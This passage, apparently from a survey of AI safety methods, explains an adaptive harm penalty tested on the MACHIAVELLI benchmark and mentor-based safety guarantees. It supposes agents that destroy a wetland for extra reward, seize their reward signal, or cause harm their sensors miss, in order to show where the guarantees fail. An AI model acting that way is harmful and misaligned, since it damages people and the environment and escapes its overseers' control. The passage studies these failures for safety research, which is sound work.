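where $\ell_t$ is the harm just observed, between 0 and 1, $\alpha$ is the tolerated average and $\eta$ is the step size. If a harmless fallback action is always available and the overseers score every other action differently from it, the long-run average harm is at most $\alpha$, whatever situations the agent meets.

A test of the method used a text adventure game from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that labels ethical violations. Without the penalty, the agent had a violation rate of 21.5 per cent and an average reward of 54. With a target of 15 per cent, the rate fell to 12.7 per cent and the reward was 55.5. With a target of 5 per cent, the rate fell to 6.2 per cent and the reward to 39.5.

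This controls frequent, minor harm well, but Overman and Bayati acknowledge that it is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes. The agent becomes more cautious only after harm happens. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, one full violation raises $\lambda$ by 0.095 and each harmless step lowers it by 0.005, so the extra caution is gone after 19 harmless steps. A single disaster in a million steps would hardly affect the average.

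A large enough task reward can also outweigh a penalty that is only one term in the same sum. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) criticises training methods that combine all norms into a single learned score, because they do not guarantee that the agent will put low impact ahead of the task when the two conflict.

### Which mentor guarantees protect the world

A mentor may avoid harm that no designer has thought to penalise. Whether the agent avoids it too depends on what the guarantee compares.

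Suppose a delivery robot gets a reward for each parcel. Its mentor drives around a wetland and delivers nine parcels an hour. The robot drives through the wetland, destroying it, and delivers ten. Because it earns more than its mentor, it satisfies the performance guarantees for Mentee, for Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent and for Ebtekar and Cohen's Golden Handcuffs agent. Those guarantees concern only reward, which in this case doesn't depend on what happens to the wetland.

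The last two agents also have guarantees about events. If a simple program could tell from the history that the robot is entering the wetland, a sufficiently cautious agent leaves the first entry to a mentor, who would drive around it. The same applies to seizing the reward signal, if a program can recognise it and no mentor has done it. Cohen and Hutter prove that, with high probability, if a plan causes such an event, the pessimistic agent assigns no value to what follows, so it has no reason to work towards the event.

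An event can be defined as the agent doing something its mentor would never do. If a program within the agent's limits can recognise this event, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never do such a thing. Ebtekar and Cohen obtain a similar result for mentors whose policies are short programs. It is natural to assume that trusted software has such a policy, but hardly natural to assume it of a person.

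An event guarantee can cover harm that the agent's sensors never detect, as long as the action that causes it is recognisable. If opening a certain valve poisons the groundwater, the history includes the first opening even if it never includes the poisoning. The guarantee fails when the danger depends on something missing from the history. A robot may have closed a press 10,000 times without harm. If a worker's hand is in the press today and no sensor detects it, the history looks the same as on any other day. A mentor standing nearby might see the hand, but the agent has no reason to hand over control.

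Plaut, Zhu and Russell's agent asks for help in unfamiliar states and learns from its mentor's choices instead of a reward, so its survival guarantee can cover the wetland example. But the guarantee assumes that the agent observes the full state, so it does not cover the example of the hand in the press either. Their later guarantee about reward covers only what the reward records.

None of these guarantees prevents harm that the mentor also causes. Suppose a gardener acting as mentor sprays a pesticide every week, unaware that it is killing the local bees. The agent may do the same without violating any of the guarantees. Spraying every day would be a new event, so a cautious enough Golden Handcuffs agent would not be the first to do it. But when the agent hands over control, the gardener may see nothing wrong with spraying again.
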